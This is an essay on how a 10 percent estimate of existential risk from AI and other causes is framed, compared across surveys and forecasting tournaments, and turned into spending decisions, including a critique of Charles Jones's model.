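# How the framing of a 10 percent catastrophe risk affects decisions about resources

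## A 10 percent risk read in two ways

Experts sometimes estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. For example, they may give artificial intelligence (AI), an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war a 10 percent chance of ending civilization. Governments, charities and individuals then have to decide how much money and labor to spend on prevention. Two people can accept the same estimate and still disagree about the spending, with one treating it as an emergency while the other concludes that things will very probably be fine. They may have good reasons to differ, such as having different events in mind or expecting different results from the money. Sometimes, though, they seem to differ only because of how the number was presented.

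A 10 percent risk of catastrophe is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly someone believes the catastrophe will happen. It cannot be a frequency, as a flood risk can, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance considers it exactly as likely as drawing a red ball at random from an urn of ten red balls and ninety white ones. Here, "mid-range probability" means a chance of roughly 5 to 30 percent, which is too large to neglect but well below even odds. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

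### The 2020 exchange

The disagreement became public among people who all took AI risk seriously. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an edition of his AI safety research newsletter, Rohin Shah (2020) summarized four conversations with researchers who were optimistic about the problem. (A longtermist gives great moral weight to the long-run future and therefore to preventing existential catastrophe.) AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had held these conversations with Shah himself, the safety researchers Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave, and the economist Robin Hanson.

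Shah estimated a chance of around 90 percent that AI would cause no existential catastrophe without additional intervention by longtermists. He expected people to foresee problems and fix them, since nobody wants to build a system that works against its makers. He also thought that racing to build AI first was a bad trade for everyone involved, because it offered a little more power for a little more risk of extinction. Much of this depended on gradual progress. He had given a 70 percent chance of doom if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, though he was far less certain of this number than of his others. The two estimates are consistent only if he gave a sudden jump a chance of about one in seven at most, because 70 percent of one seventh is already 10 percent. A reader who accepts his 70 percent figure but thinks a sudden jump has a 50 percent chance would put the total risk at 35 percent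 or more.

Shah also posted the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources. One reader was sympathetic to many of the points but puzzled by the framing. The reader took the title to mean that longtermists should care less about AI risk, although the researchers in the conversations supported safety research. To this reader, the remaining 10 percent sounded like "a problem of catastrophic proportions", and people should therefore spend many more resources on reducing existential risk, though perhaps more on strategy than on technical safety work.

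A second reader, reallyeli, had the same reaction and mentally checked that a 10 percent chance still merited action. But reallyeli thought people should be able to discuss guesses about the truth "merely on the level of what's true", without considering what else a statement might signal, because finding the truth is already hard enough.

Shah broadly agreed with reallyeli and told the first reader that he and Hanson did believe longtermists should care less about AI risk. He, Christiano and Gleave still supported safety research because a 10 percent risk is large, although he did not think the figure was robust, since more evidence or thought might well change it. He was claiming that longtermists "currently overestimate the magnitude of AI risk", not that AI would definitely go well and nobody should work on it. He thought this mattered for choosing what to work on, because someone who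 believes in a shaky 10 percent might find biosecurity or global governance more important. He had not checked whether this was so, and AI safety was clearly where he himself had a comparative advantage. The first reader thanked him and also agreed with reallyeli, but nobody changed their estimate of the risk.

The two positions are compatible. The reader and Shah judged 10 percent against different reference points: the reader compared it with a world in which nothing threatens us, and Shah compared it with the higher estimates that he took other longtermists to hold. The reference point can reverse the practical conclusion. If a foundation that has planned around a 30 percent risk and a government that has planned around none both come to believe 10 percent, the foundation has a reason to move some money elsewhere and the government has a reason to start spending. The reader and Shah were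 also thinking about different resources. The reader meant everything that goes into existential risk reduction, while Shah meant the attention of one small community, so "many more resources" and "care less" need not conflict as advice.

A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice caused by describing the same facts differently. The standard example compares a 90 percent chance of survival with a 10 percent chance of death. Shah's title is a less clean case because it gave no number and hinted at the direction in which he wanted readers to revise their views. The first reader took it to mean that longtermists should care less, and Shah confirmed that he thought so. The wording may have made the risk feel smaller, but it did not mislead this reader about Shah's opinion.

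The principle that reallyeli defended is attractive, since an estimate that somebody has adjusted to produce the right reaction is useless to everyone else. But secondary messages still have effects. Hanson complained in his interview that AI safety has thousands of "fans" who turn researchers' nuanced views into confident predictions of doom, and that people will stop listening when doom fails to arrive. This seems a good reason to state the recommendation separately from the estimate, but a poor reason to adjust the estimate itself.

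### Ten percent in 1939

People in this debate often retell an older quarrel over the same number. The philosopher Toby Ord includes it in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. The first-hand account is in the physicist Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), which his widow co-edited from tapes he recorded about twenty years after the events, so the dialogue is one participant's memory.

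In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons. If the splitting released more neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard thought this release very likely and wanted to keep the subject from the Germans. He asked Isidor Rabi, a fellow physicist, to raise this with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to find out why, and Fermi explained that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi objected that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him he had a ten percent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

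Rabi accepted Fermi's estimate of ten percent but objected to calling it "remote." The word describes a small probability, but it also implies that a sensible person may ignore the possibility. Whether a ten percent chance can be ignored depends on what happens if the event occurs, and Fermi called it remote without addressing the consequences. Rabi also applied the estimate to a different event. Fermi's ten percent was for the neutrons and the chain reaction, while Rabi was talking about death from a bomb, which required several further steps and was therefore less likely. I think most readers would agree that Rabi's objection still holds, because even a fraction of ten percent is a lot when lives depend on it.

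Szilard remembered that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, which fits a scientist's usual caution about claiming too much. Szilard, who feared a bomb, thought it meant assuming the worst and taking every necessary precaution. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers 2002) quotes Szilard's remark that he and Fermi rarely disagreed on "matters scientific or technical", and places their sharp differences elsewhere. The remark fits their later collaboration better than this first conversation. "Very likely" and "ten percent" are different forecasts, so Fermi and Rabi are the clearer example of two people reading the same number differently.

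Fermi set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons, which counts against the charge by some later readers that he acted as if his ten percent were zero. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium, and saw the neutrons with his colleague Walter Zinn in a single afternoon, on March 3, 1939. Testing took little effort, and Fermi and Szilard both did it despite their different expectations. They disagreed about secrecy, which was a large sacrifice for a working scientist. Fermi wanted to publish, gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, and then insisted again after a French group had reported the same discovery. The head of the department finally decided in favor of publication.

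*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the companion website to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells the story with a different outcome. In its version, Fermi reconsiders after Rabi's reply and loses the argument about publishing, whereas in Szilard's own account of 1939, Szilard lost it. The page accepts that a sufficiently remote possibility of death isn't worth worrying about, but does not consider 10 percent remote. It also asks where Fermi got his figure and what physical argument supported it. An expert's first estimate may reflect little more than a feeling that big ideas seldom work out.

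### Beliefs and budgets

Deciding where the next dollar or hour of work should go takes more than an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A project's value is roughly the amount by which it lowers the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by how much the catastrophe would destroy. By this measure, lowering the risk of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent does as much good as lowering the risk of an equally destructive one from 50 percent to 45 percent.

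The four AI Impacts interviews show how widely optimists' advice can differ. In Shah's summary, Christiano thought that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5 percent because so few people were working on it. He therefore thought it a very valuable area to work on. Hanson thought that perhaps a hundred people should pay attention to the problem, and that resources were better saved for later because most effort would be wasted until somebody had a concrete design to work on. Shah agreed with almost all of Hanson's case, though he noticed that it was an argument against his own job. Gleave used 10 percent differently, as the chance that safety is as hard as the most pessimistic researchers suppose. He argued for safety work on other grounds. Several organizations were trying hard to build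 a transformative technology, and the field was not doing the careful engineering that would make it reliable.

Christiano's 10 percent also led to a dispute about what kind of quantity it was. He had reasoned that few things can each remove a tenth of the future's value, because otherwise almost no value would remain. A hundred such losses in a row would leave less than a hundredth of one percent. Readers objected that we might live in such a fragile world. A defender replied that sturdier worlds, if they are at all likely, contain thousands of times more expected value and should therefore guide our decisions. That is a reason to act as if the world were sturdy, but it is not evidence that it is. One critic compared the argument to falling from a 90-story building, where most of the value lies in the cases where there happens to be a net, even though there probably isn't one.

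In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that when colleagues confidently dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether the dispute is "empirical or decision-theoretic". They may believe that the risk is negligible, or that people should ignore it even though it is not. Evidence about AI could change the first belief but would do little to change the second. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* is closer to Shah's reasoning. It argues that if AI progress is slow enough, people will have time to invest in defensive technology and in AI systems that oversee other AI systems, which weakens the classic argument for doom and, as the title suggests, leaves room for other causes.

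### Who gives numbers near 10 percent

Estimates around 10 percent remain common among AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 and published the study in a journal in 2025. The median estimate for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control was 5 percent under two wordings of the question and 10 percent under a third. The respondents answered before the rapid advances of 2025 and 2026, so they might well answer differently now. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk far higher. They expect superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone.

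Some of these 10 percent estimates may reflect how little anyone knows. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, observed in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyze. He thought it can be reasonable, on first hearing of such a risk, to assign something like a 10 percent chance to the hypothesis that it leads to an existentially bad outcome by default. Such an estimate is a starting point for inquiry, unlike a 10 percent estimate that has survived years of attempts to refute it.

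### Possible explanations

The disagreement between Shah and his reader has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. If people use the same number for different events, or assume different things about what others will do, much of the disagreement should disappear once they spell these out. If they disagree about what money can achieve, they should still disagree about budgets after agreeing on the event, and evidence about particular projects should change their minds. Others may accept the risk because they expect large benefits from the technology, and they would refuse the same 10 percent risk without those benefits. People who doubt the quality of the estimate would prefer research to costly precautions.

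If framing affects the decision, the same person, with the same facts and values, should want to spend more after reading about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe than after reading about a 90 percent chance of safety. The person's preferred spending should also shift if they have just seen an estimate of 50 percent, or of 1 percent, because that changes their reference point. If people give a 10 percent chance more or less weight in their choices than its size warrants, agreeing on the number will not make them agree on the response, however the risk is worded. The word "overestimate" is also ambiguous, because a person can use it to correct a probability, a level of worry or a budget.

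## When two estimates of 10 percent are different estimates

People who quote a 10 percent risk from AI often leave out which outcome they mean, how soon it might happen, and what they assume other people will do about it. They also rarely mention how the number was obtained, although changing the question can change the answer considerably.

### The event

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much a risk estimate depends on the event being forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about short-term events. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar and the institute later published the forecasts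 about AI, which covered both "catastrophe", defined as the death of more than 10 percent of all humans within a five-year period, and "extinction", defined as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from AI: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
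| Extinction from AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

A typical AI expert in the tournament could truthfully give a risk of about 10 percent this century and mean the death of a tenth of humanity, while putting the risk of extinction at about 3 percent. A government might respond to both risks in much the same way, since 800 million deaths would be the worst disaster in history. A longtermist would treat them differently, because humanity could probably recover from losing a tenth of its people. The 3 percent estimate is uncertain. Only 29 AI experts gave a forecast for extinction by 2100, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) quote a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 percent for the experts' median.

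Neither event is the same as existential catastrophe. If AI systems permanently took all power from people but left them alive, humanity's prospects would be gone, but the tournament's questions would not cover it. The survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked most respondents about a wider event: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in about other outcomes. A headline that calls the survey's result a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

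Readers can easily miss such differences in comparison tables. Hadshar lists an estimate of about 14 percent by 2070, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, beside the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe. According to a footnote, Carlsmith's event is AI systems seeking power in unintended ways and doing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage, which could happen without anyone dying. The same table gives his estimate for the event closest to extinction as 5 percent.

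An estimate can also cover only some causes. When a reader asked Shah what his 10 percent covered, he answered that it included only the risk from AI systems that work against people's intentions. It left out deliberate misuse and indirect dangers such as AI forcing leaders to make nuclear decisions faster. Someone who worries about all of these could accept Shah's number and still estimate a higher total risk.

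### The period

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance *h* of happening in every year that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through *n* years is then (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If the total risk is 10 percent, this must equal 0.9, so *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/*n*). Over a century that comes to about 0.105 percent a year, and over a decade to about 1.05 percent a year. (Simple division gives 0.1 and 1 percent, which is slightly too low because each later year adds risk only in the cases where the catastrophe has not yet occurred.)

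A 10 percent risk of catastrophe by 2036 means about ten times as much risk per year, on average, as a 10 percent risk by 2126. If the risk then stays at 10 percent per decade, the total over ten decades is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, compared with 10 percent under the second estimate.

Few people believe that the risk from AI is the same every year, though assuming so is convenient. The medians of the tournament's AI experts imply a catastrophe risk of roughly 0.04 percent a year until 2030, 0.24 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.15 percent a year for the rest of the century. (This treats the three medians as one person's view, which they may not be.) On these figures, the annual risk is highest between 2030 and 2050, and a plan that spreads prevention evenly over the century would not account for that.

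Some questions have no time limit. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, describes online surveys in which the social scientist Spencer Greenberg asked people for the chance of human extinction. One group, given no time limit, gave a median of 75 percent, which is reasonable because humanity will presumably die out eventually. A separate national poll had found that the median American put the chance of extinction from climate change at around 1 in 3. Greenberg got a similar figure with the same question, but the median fell to 1 percent when he added "in the next 50 years".

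For AI, the time limit made much less difference. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of researchers about the risk of extinction or disempowerment at any time, and another about the risk within the next 100 years. Both medians were 5 percent, and the means were 16.2 and 14.4 percent. Perhaps the researchers expected any such disaster to come within a century, or perhaps those without a time limit assumed one.

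### The condition

Shah's 10 percent in the 2020 exchange assumed that longtermists would do nothing more about AI. In a discussion of his interview, he also gave a figure that included their work. He supposed they might halve the risk to 5 percent, a number he called "very made up", even more so than the 10 percent. If they put in surprisingly large extra effort, he guessed about 3 or 4 percent. He had also recently become more worried about sudden jumps in AI capabilities, which raised his estimate without longtermists to roughly 15 percent and his estimate with them to roughly 9 percent.

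Toby Ord also estimates a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years. But his estimate already allows for the possibility that humanity takes these risks very seriously and responds well, so it should be compared with Shah's 1 in 20, not Shah's 1 in 10. If Ord agreed that longtermists halve the risk, his estimate without them would be about 20 percent.

Ord's estimate rises from 10 percent to 20 percent if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less everything the human mind can, arrives this century. The two figures are consistent if AGI has about an even chance of arriving and AI poses little existential risk otherwise. Shah thought assuming AGI would barely change his own estimate of 5 percent, so he put the real gap between himself and Ord at a factor of four, which he considered small given how uncertain they both were.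 According to Shah, Ord prefers estimates without conditions because it is usually unclear what a condition includes. But readers must then guess how much prevention the author expects.

This matters most when people use an estimate to argue about prevention itself. Let *q* be the chance that people make a serious effort. The overall risk is then

risk = *q* × (risk with the effort) + (1 − *q*) × (risk without it).

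With Shah's original numbers, the overall risk is 5 percent if the effort is certain to happen and 10 percent if it is certain not to. An official who read "5 percent", found this tolerable and cancelled the safety program would set *q* to zero and raise the risk to 10 percent. The 5 percent estimate was correct only as long as nobody used it to justify cancelling the program. A town that stops maintaining its levee because it has so few floods makes the same mistake.

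The 5 percent alone does not show whether the program is any good, either. The program is extremely valuable if the risk without it would be 50 percent, and useless if the risk would still be 5 percent. Its effect is the difference between the risk with the program and the risk without it. A donor can also make the opposite mistake by taking Shah's 1 in 10 as the risk that remains, which ignores the work that other longtermists are already doing.

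Forecasters who give low estimates often assume that people will act to prevent a catastrophe, without saying how much this lowers the risk. Hadshar collected arguments for lower risk from the tournament's teams, including that regulation of AI would succeed, that the field of AI safety would keep growing and that humans would defend themselves. A politician who cited the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as a reason not to regulate AI would be arguing against the regulation that some of those forecasts assume.

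Estimates of extinction risk also depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. Both groups had expected slower progress than has occurred. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave only a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Their overall estimates therefore gave too much weight to scenarios in which AI progresses slowly. The estimates that assume AGI deserve more attention for that reason, although they are not necessarily right. Participants'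 accuracy on the short-term questions was not associated with any particular view of the long-term risks.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts directly about the speed of AI progress and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. In this second, rapid scenario, the median estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause is 15 percent.

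The 2026 panel's 10 percent estimate assumes rapid progress and refers to an event that most of humanity survives. Turning it into an overall risk would require the probability of rapid progress. The panel's first report appeared to give that probability as 23 percent, but a critic pointed out in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, that the question had asked what share of the panelists would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23 percent of panelists. Someone who is nearly sure that progress will be slow could give this answer, and so could someone who expects fast progress but thinks the panel will be split about whether it happened. The institute corrected the wording.

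### The question

The largest known effect of question format on estimates of extinction risk comes from a survey the institute ran alongside the tournament. When 912 college graduates were asked for percentages, their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI, not far from the experts' answers. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimates fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

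Five percent is 1 in 20, so the estimate fell by a factor of 750,000. The second answer is not good evidence of what the graduates really believed. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from non-human causes alone, such as asteroids, was 0.0043 percent, or about 1 in 23,000. The graduates' answer for all causes was more than 600 times lower. Many of them probably had no settled estimate and judged from the question how large a reasonable answer would be.

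The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, so it cannot show which mattered. Readers debated this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One saw strong evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just seen, and thought it worked in both directions, because a request for a percentage pulls people toward the range from 1 to 99. A second reader suspected that the string of very unlikely examples had more effect than the format. The first replied that people mostly see odds used for rare events like winning the lottery, and percentages for things like elections, so the format should have an effect even with few examples. The first reader also sketched an experiment that could separate the two effects. One group would see the lightning and president examples as percentages, and another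 would see "1 in X" with everyday examples, such as a die landing on five.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The first reader accepted this but pointed out that an effect far smaller than a factor of nearly a million would still be large. If the new format lowered the experts' answers by only a factor of a thousand, their 3 percent estimate for AI extinction would become 0.003 percent, and few people would cite that as a reason for alarm.

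Nobody seems to have published the experiment that the readers proposed. Grace wrote in October 2025 that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once. The institute has listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its upcoming work. Greenberg's surveys are an older sign of the same instability. The median estimate for extinction within 50 years was 1 in 10 million in his first survey and 1 in 100 in the highest of three replications.

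Grace doubts that the effect undermines her own survey. She argues that a researcher who really believes in a risk of 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 and is unlikely to enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or 50 percent, which are hard to explain as attempts to report a tiny number. Finally, people who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI have presumably come across other rare events, yet AI Impacts finds that they give similar or somewhat higher estimates. This last argument is weaker, because people who think the risk is high have more reason to keep thinking about it.

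Her survey does show smaller effects of wording. Grace and colleagues report a median of 5 percent for the two versions of the extinction question that asked about "future AI advances" in general, and 10 percent for the version that asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to disaster and cannot be more likely than all of them together. No respondent contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong may make the disaster easier to imagine.

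The doubling from 5 to 10 percent exaggerates the difference between the two groups' answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median tends to jump from one to the next. According to Grace and colleagues, 47 percent of those who saw the general question gave a risk of at least 10 percent, compared with 51 percent of those who saw the question about control. That four-point difference was enough to raise the median to 10 percent. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians, though from much smaller groups, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

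A fourth question asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5 percent, but the mean was 9 percent, compared with 16 percent for the general question about extinction. One would expect a higher mean, since assuming that such machines will exist should raise the risk. Respondents who would otherwise have given very high numbers may have lowered them to leave room for the good outcomes.

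Changing the question and the audience together can move the result much further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that adapted the researchers' general question by adding the word "unimpeded" in parentheses and offering ranges instead of a blank space. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range. The paper attributes the gap partly to these changes, but also to the kind of people who attend such events and to more than two years of AI progress. "Unimpeded" alone could explain a good deal of the gap, because respondents may leave out anything people might do to prevent the disaster, much as Shah's condition left out the longtermists.

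Grace ran another round of the survey in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as coming soon, so the 2023 answers remain the usual standard of comparison. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared them in November 2026 with the answers 241 AI language models gave to the general question, worded identically. The models' median was 10 percent, twice the researchers'. The middle nine-tenths of the models' estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Almost a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo training data that includes published polls. Citing the models' 10 percent as support for the human estimates may therefore count the same people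 twice.

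## What a 10 percent risk implies about spending

Suppose two officials agree that a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening this century, and they mean the same event and assume the same prevention efforts. They still cannot derive a budget from that number alone, because they also need to know how much spending would reduce the risk. They should spend nothing on prevention if nothing they could buy would change the risk, but $1 million if a repair at that price would eliminate it.

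### Where the next dollar should go

Marginal risk reduction is how far the probability of catastrophe falls when someone spends one more unit of money or labor. As with a whole project, the value of the next dollar is

marginal risk reduction × loss averted.

A foundation that divides a fixed sum between two risks should give each dollar to the risk where this product is larger. If its last dollar for AI safety did less good than another dollar would do against pandemics, moving that dollar would lower the total expected loss. The foundation should keep moving money until the last dollar does the same amount of good in both areas. The difference usually closes as money moves, because people tend to fund the best projects first and each further dollar then achieves less.

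Spending money where it reduces expected harm the most can favor the smaller risk. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, an engineered pandemic has a 1 percent chance, and the two would be equally destructive. Another $100 million of AI safety research would lower the AI risk from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. The same sum spent on vaccines and air filters would lower the pandemic risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. The pandemic work should get the next $100 million because it removes ten times as much risk, even though the AI catastrophe is ten times as likely. If the AI catastrophe were twenty times as destructive as the pandemic, the money should go to AI safety research instead.

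The size of the risk still matters, and economists have a convenient way to show how. The elasticity of a risk to spending is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. By this definition,

marginal risk reduction = elasticity × risk ÷ current spending.

If a 10 percent risk and a 1 percent risk have the same elasticity and the same current spending, the next dollar reduces the larger risk by ten times as much. The intuition that a bigger risk deserves more money is therefore partly right. But if the world already spends $10 billion a year on the larger risk and only $100 million on the smaller one, the next dollar reduces the smaller risk by ten times as much.

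The effect of a project also depends on which other projects exist. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give an example with invented numbers in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* In it, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than a thousand people this decade, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratory research would halve the chance of an outbreak. A network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. If an advocate for each measure promises half a point, each is right about their own measure taken alone, but the two together remove only three quarters of a point.

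### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to national income in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumed that companies will build advanced AI and asked how much a country should spend on making it safer.

His model has a typical person who divides an income between consumption, *c*, and risk reduction, *x*. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximize

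*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*,

where *u* is the satisfaction from consumption and β is a discount for the future. One more dollar of risk reduction costs *u*′(*c*), the satisfaction that a dollar of consumption would have given. It lowers the risk by −δ′(*x*), the marginal risk reduction, and that is worth −δ′(*x*)β*V*. The person should keep spending until the cost and the benefit are equal:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*.

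Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u*′(*c*)*c* gives a simpler version:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = elasticity × risk × value of life.

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to risk reduction, and 1 − *s* is the share the person consumes. The value of life is the discounted worth of the person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. US agencies use about $10 million per life when they write safety rules. This figure comes from what people pay for small reductions in danger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death values a life at $10 million. Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 per person in 2023, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption.

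At a 10 percent risk with an elasticity of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.1 × 180 = 0.18. The share *s* is then 0.18 ÷ 1.18, or about 15 percent of income. With an elasticity of 0.001, the right-hand side is 0.018 and the share is just under 2 percent. With an elasticity of zero, the person should spend nothing.

With an elasticity of 0.01, a 1 percent larger budget lowers the risk from 10 percent to 9.999 percent. With an elasticity of 0.001, it lowers the risk to 9.9999 percent. Nobody could tell the two apart by observation. Jones thought 0.01 was a plausible minimum, and combined with a 1 percent risk, it led him to a budget of 1.8 percent of income. He offered no data for that minimum, and there may be none. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, put two question marks over this step.

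For his main results, Jones replaced the fixed elasticity with a curve. In his baseline, the risk over the next ten years is 1 percent without any spending, and unlimited spending could halve it. Spending one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. Jones calculated that the best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, leaving a risk of 0.67 percent. For comparison, he estimated that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

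His budgets rise more slowly than the risk. When he quadrupled the risk from 0.5 to 2 percent, the best share less than tripled, from 8.3 to 23.2 percent of GDP. The share fell both when he assumed spending was less effective and when he assumed it was more effective. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the share dropped to 7.2 percent, because the money achieved so little. If it would remove four-fifths, the share dropped to 12.5 percent, because a smaller budget was enough to remove most of that risk. Evidence that safety research works better than expected may therefore be a reason to spend less on it.

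Jones knew his inputs were guesses, so he also drew 10 million combinations of them at random. In one version he raised the upper limit for the risk from 2 to 10 percent. In another he gave weight to one future generation as large as the present one.

| | Risk of 0–2%, present people only | Risk of 0–2%, plus one future generation | Risk of 0–10%, present people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
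| Combinations with a best share of zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Combinations with a best share of at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

### When the best budget is zero

The zeros come from combinations in which the first dollar already costs more than it is worth. Jones derived an approximate test for this. The best budget is zero if

*ξ* × *T* × *W* < 1,

where *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline *ξ* is 0.5 and *T* is 10. *W* is 0.6, because the removable risk is 0.5 percent and a life is worth about 120 years of consumption after Jones adjusts for aging and discounts the future. The product is 3, so some spending is worthwhile. At a 10 percent risk *W* is 6 and the product is 30. Mitigation would then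 have to be thirty times less effective before the best budget was zero.

But the calculation appears to mix units. In the baseline, removing all of the removable risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so the spending would not be worthwhile. Jones seems to count income by the decade when he works out what the spending achieves, but by the year when he works out what the lives are worth. If he counted by the decade throughout, a life would be worth 12 decades of consumption, and the factor *T* would drop out of the test.

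The product is then 0.3 at a 1 percent risk and 3 at a 10 percent risk. On Jones's other baseline assumptions, a country should therefore spend nothing on a 1 percent risk and 15.8 percent of GDP a year on a 10 percent risk, and that spending would lower the 10 percent risk to 6.7 percent. The same correction would put more zeros in every column of the table. It also affects the simpler formula, in which 15 percent was a share of a single year's income. If people spent for ten years at an elasticity of 0.01, the best share would be about 2 percent a year.

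Even a 10 percent risk may not justify any spending. For someone who thinks money could remove at most a tenth of the risk, instead of half, the product is 0.6 and the budget is zero.

On the other hand, Jones's curve probably understates what the first few billion dollars could do. On that curve, the first dollar is only about 1.4 times as effective as the average dollar would be if we spent a year's GDP. The best researchers and most promising projects would presumably get money first, and their work should be far more valuable than that of the last people hired with $30 trillion. So the correction weakens Jones's argument for spending several percent of GDP on a 1 percent risk much more than it weakens the argument for spending more than we do now.

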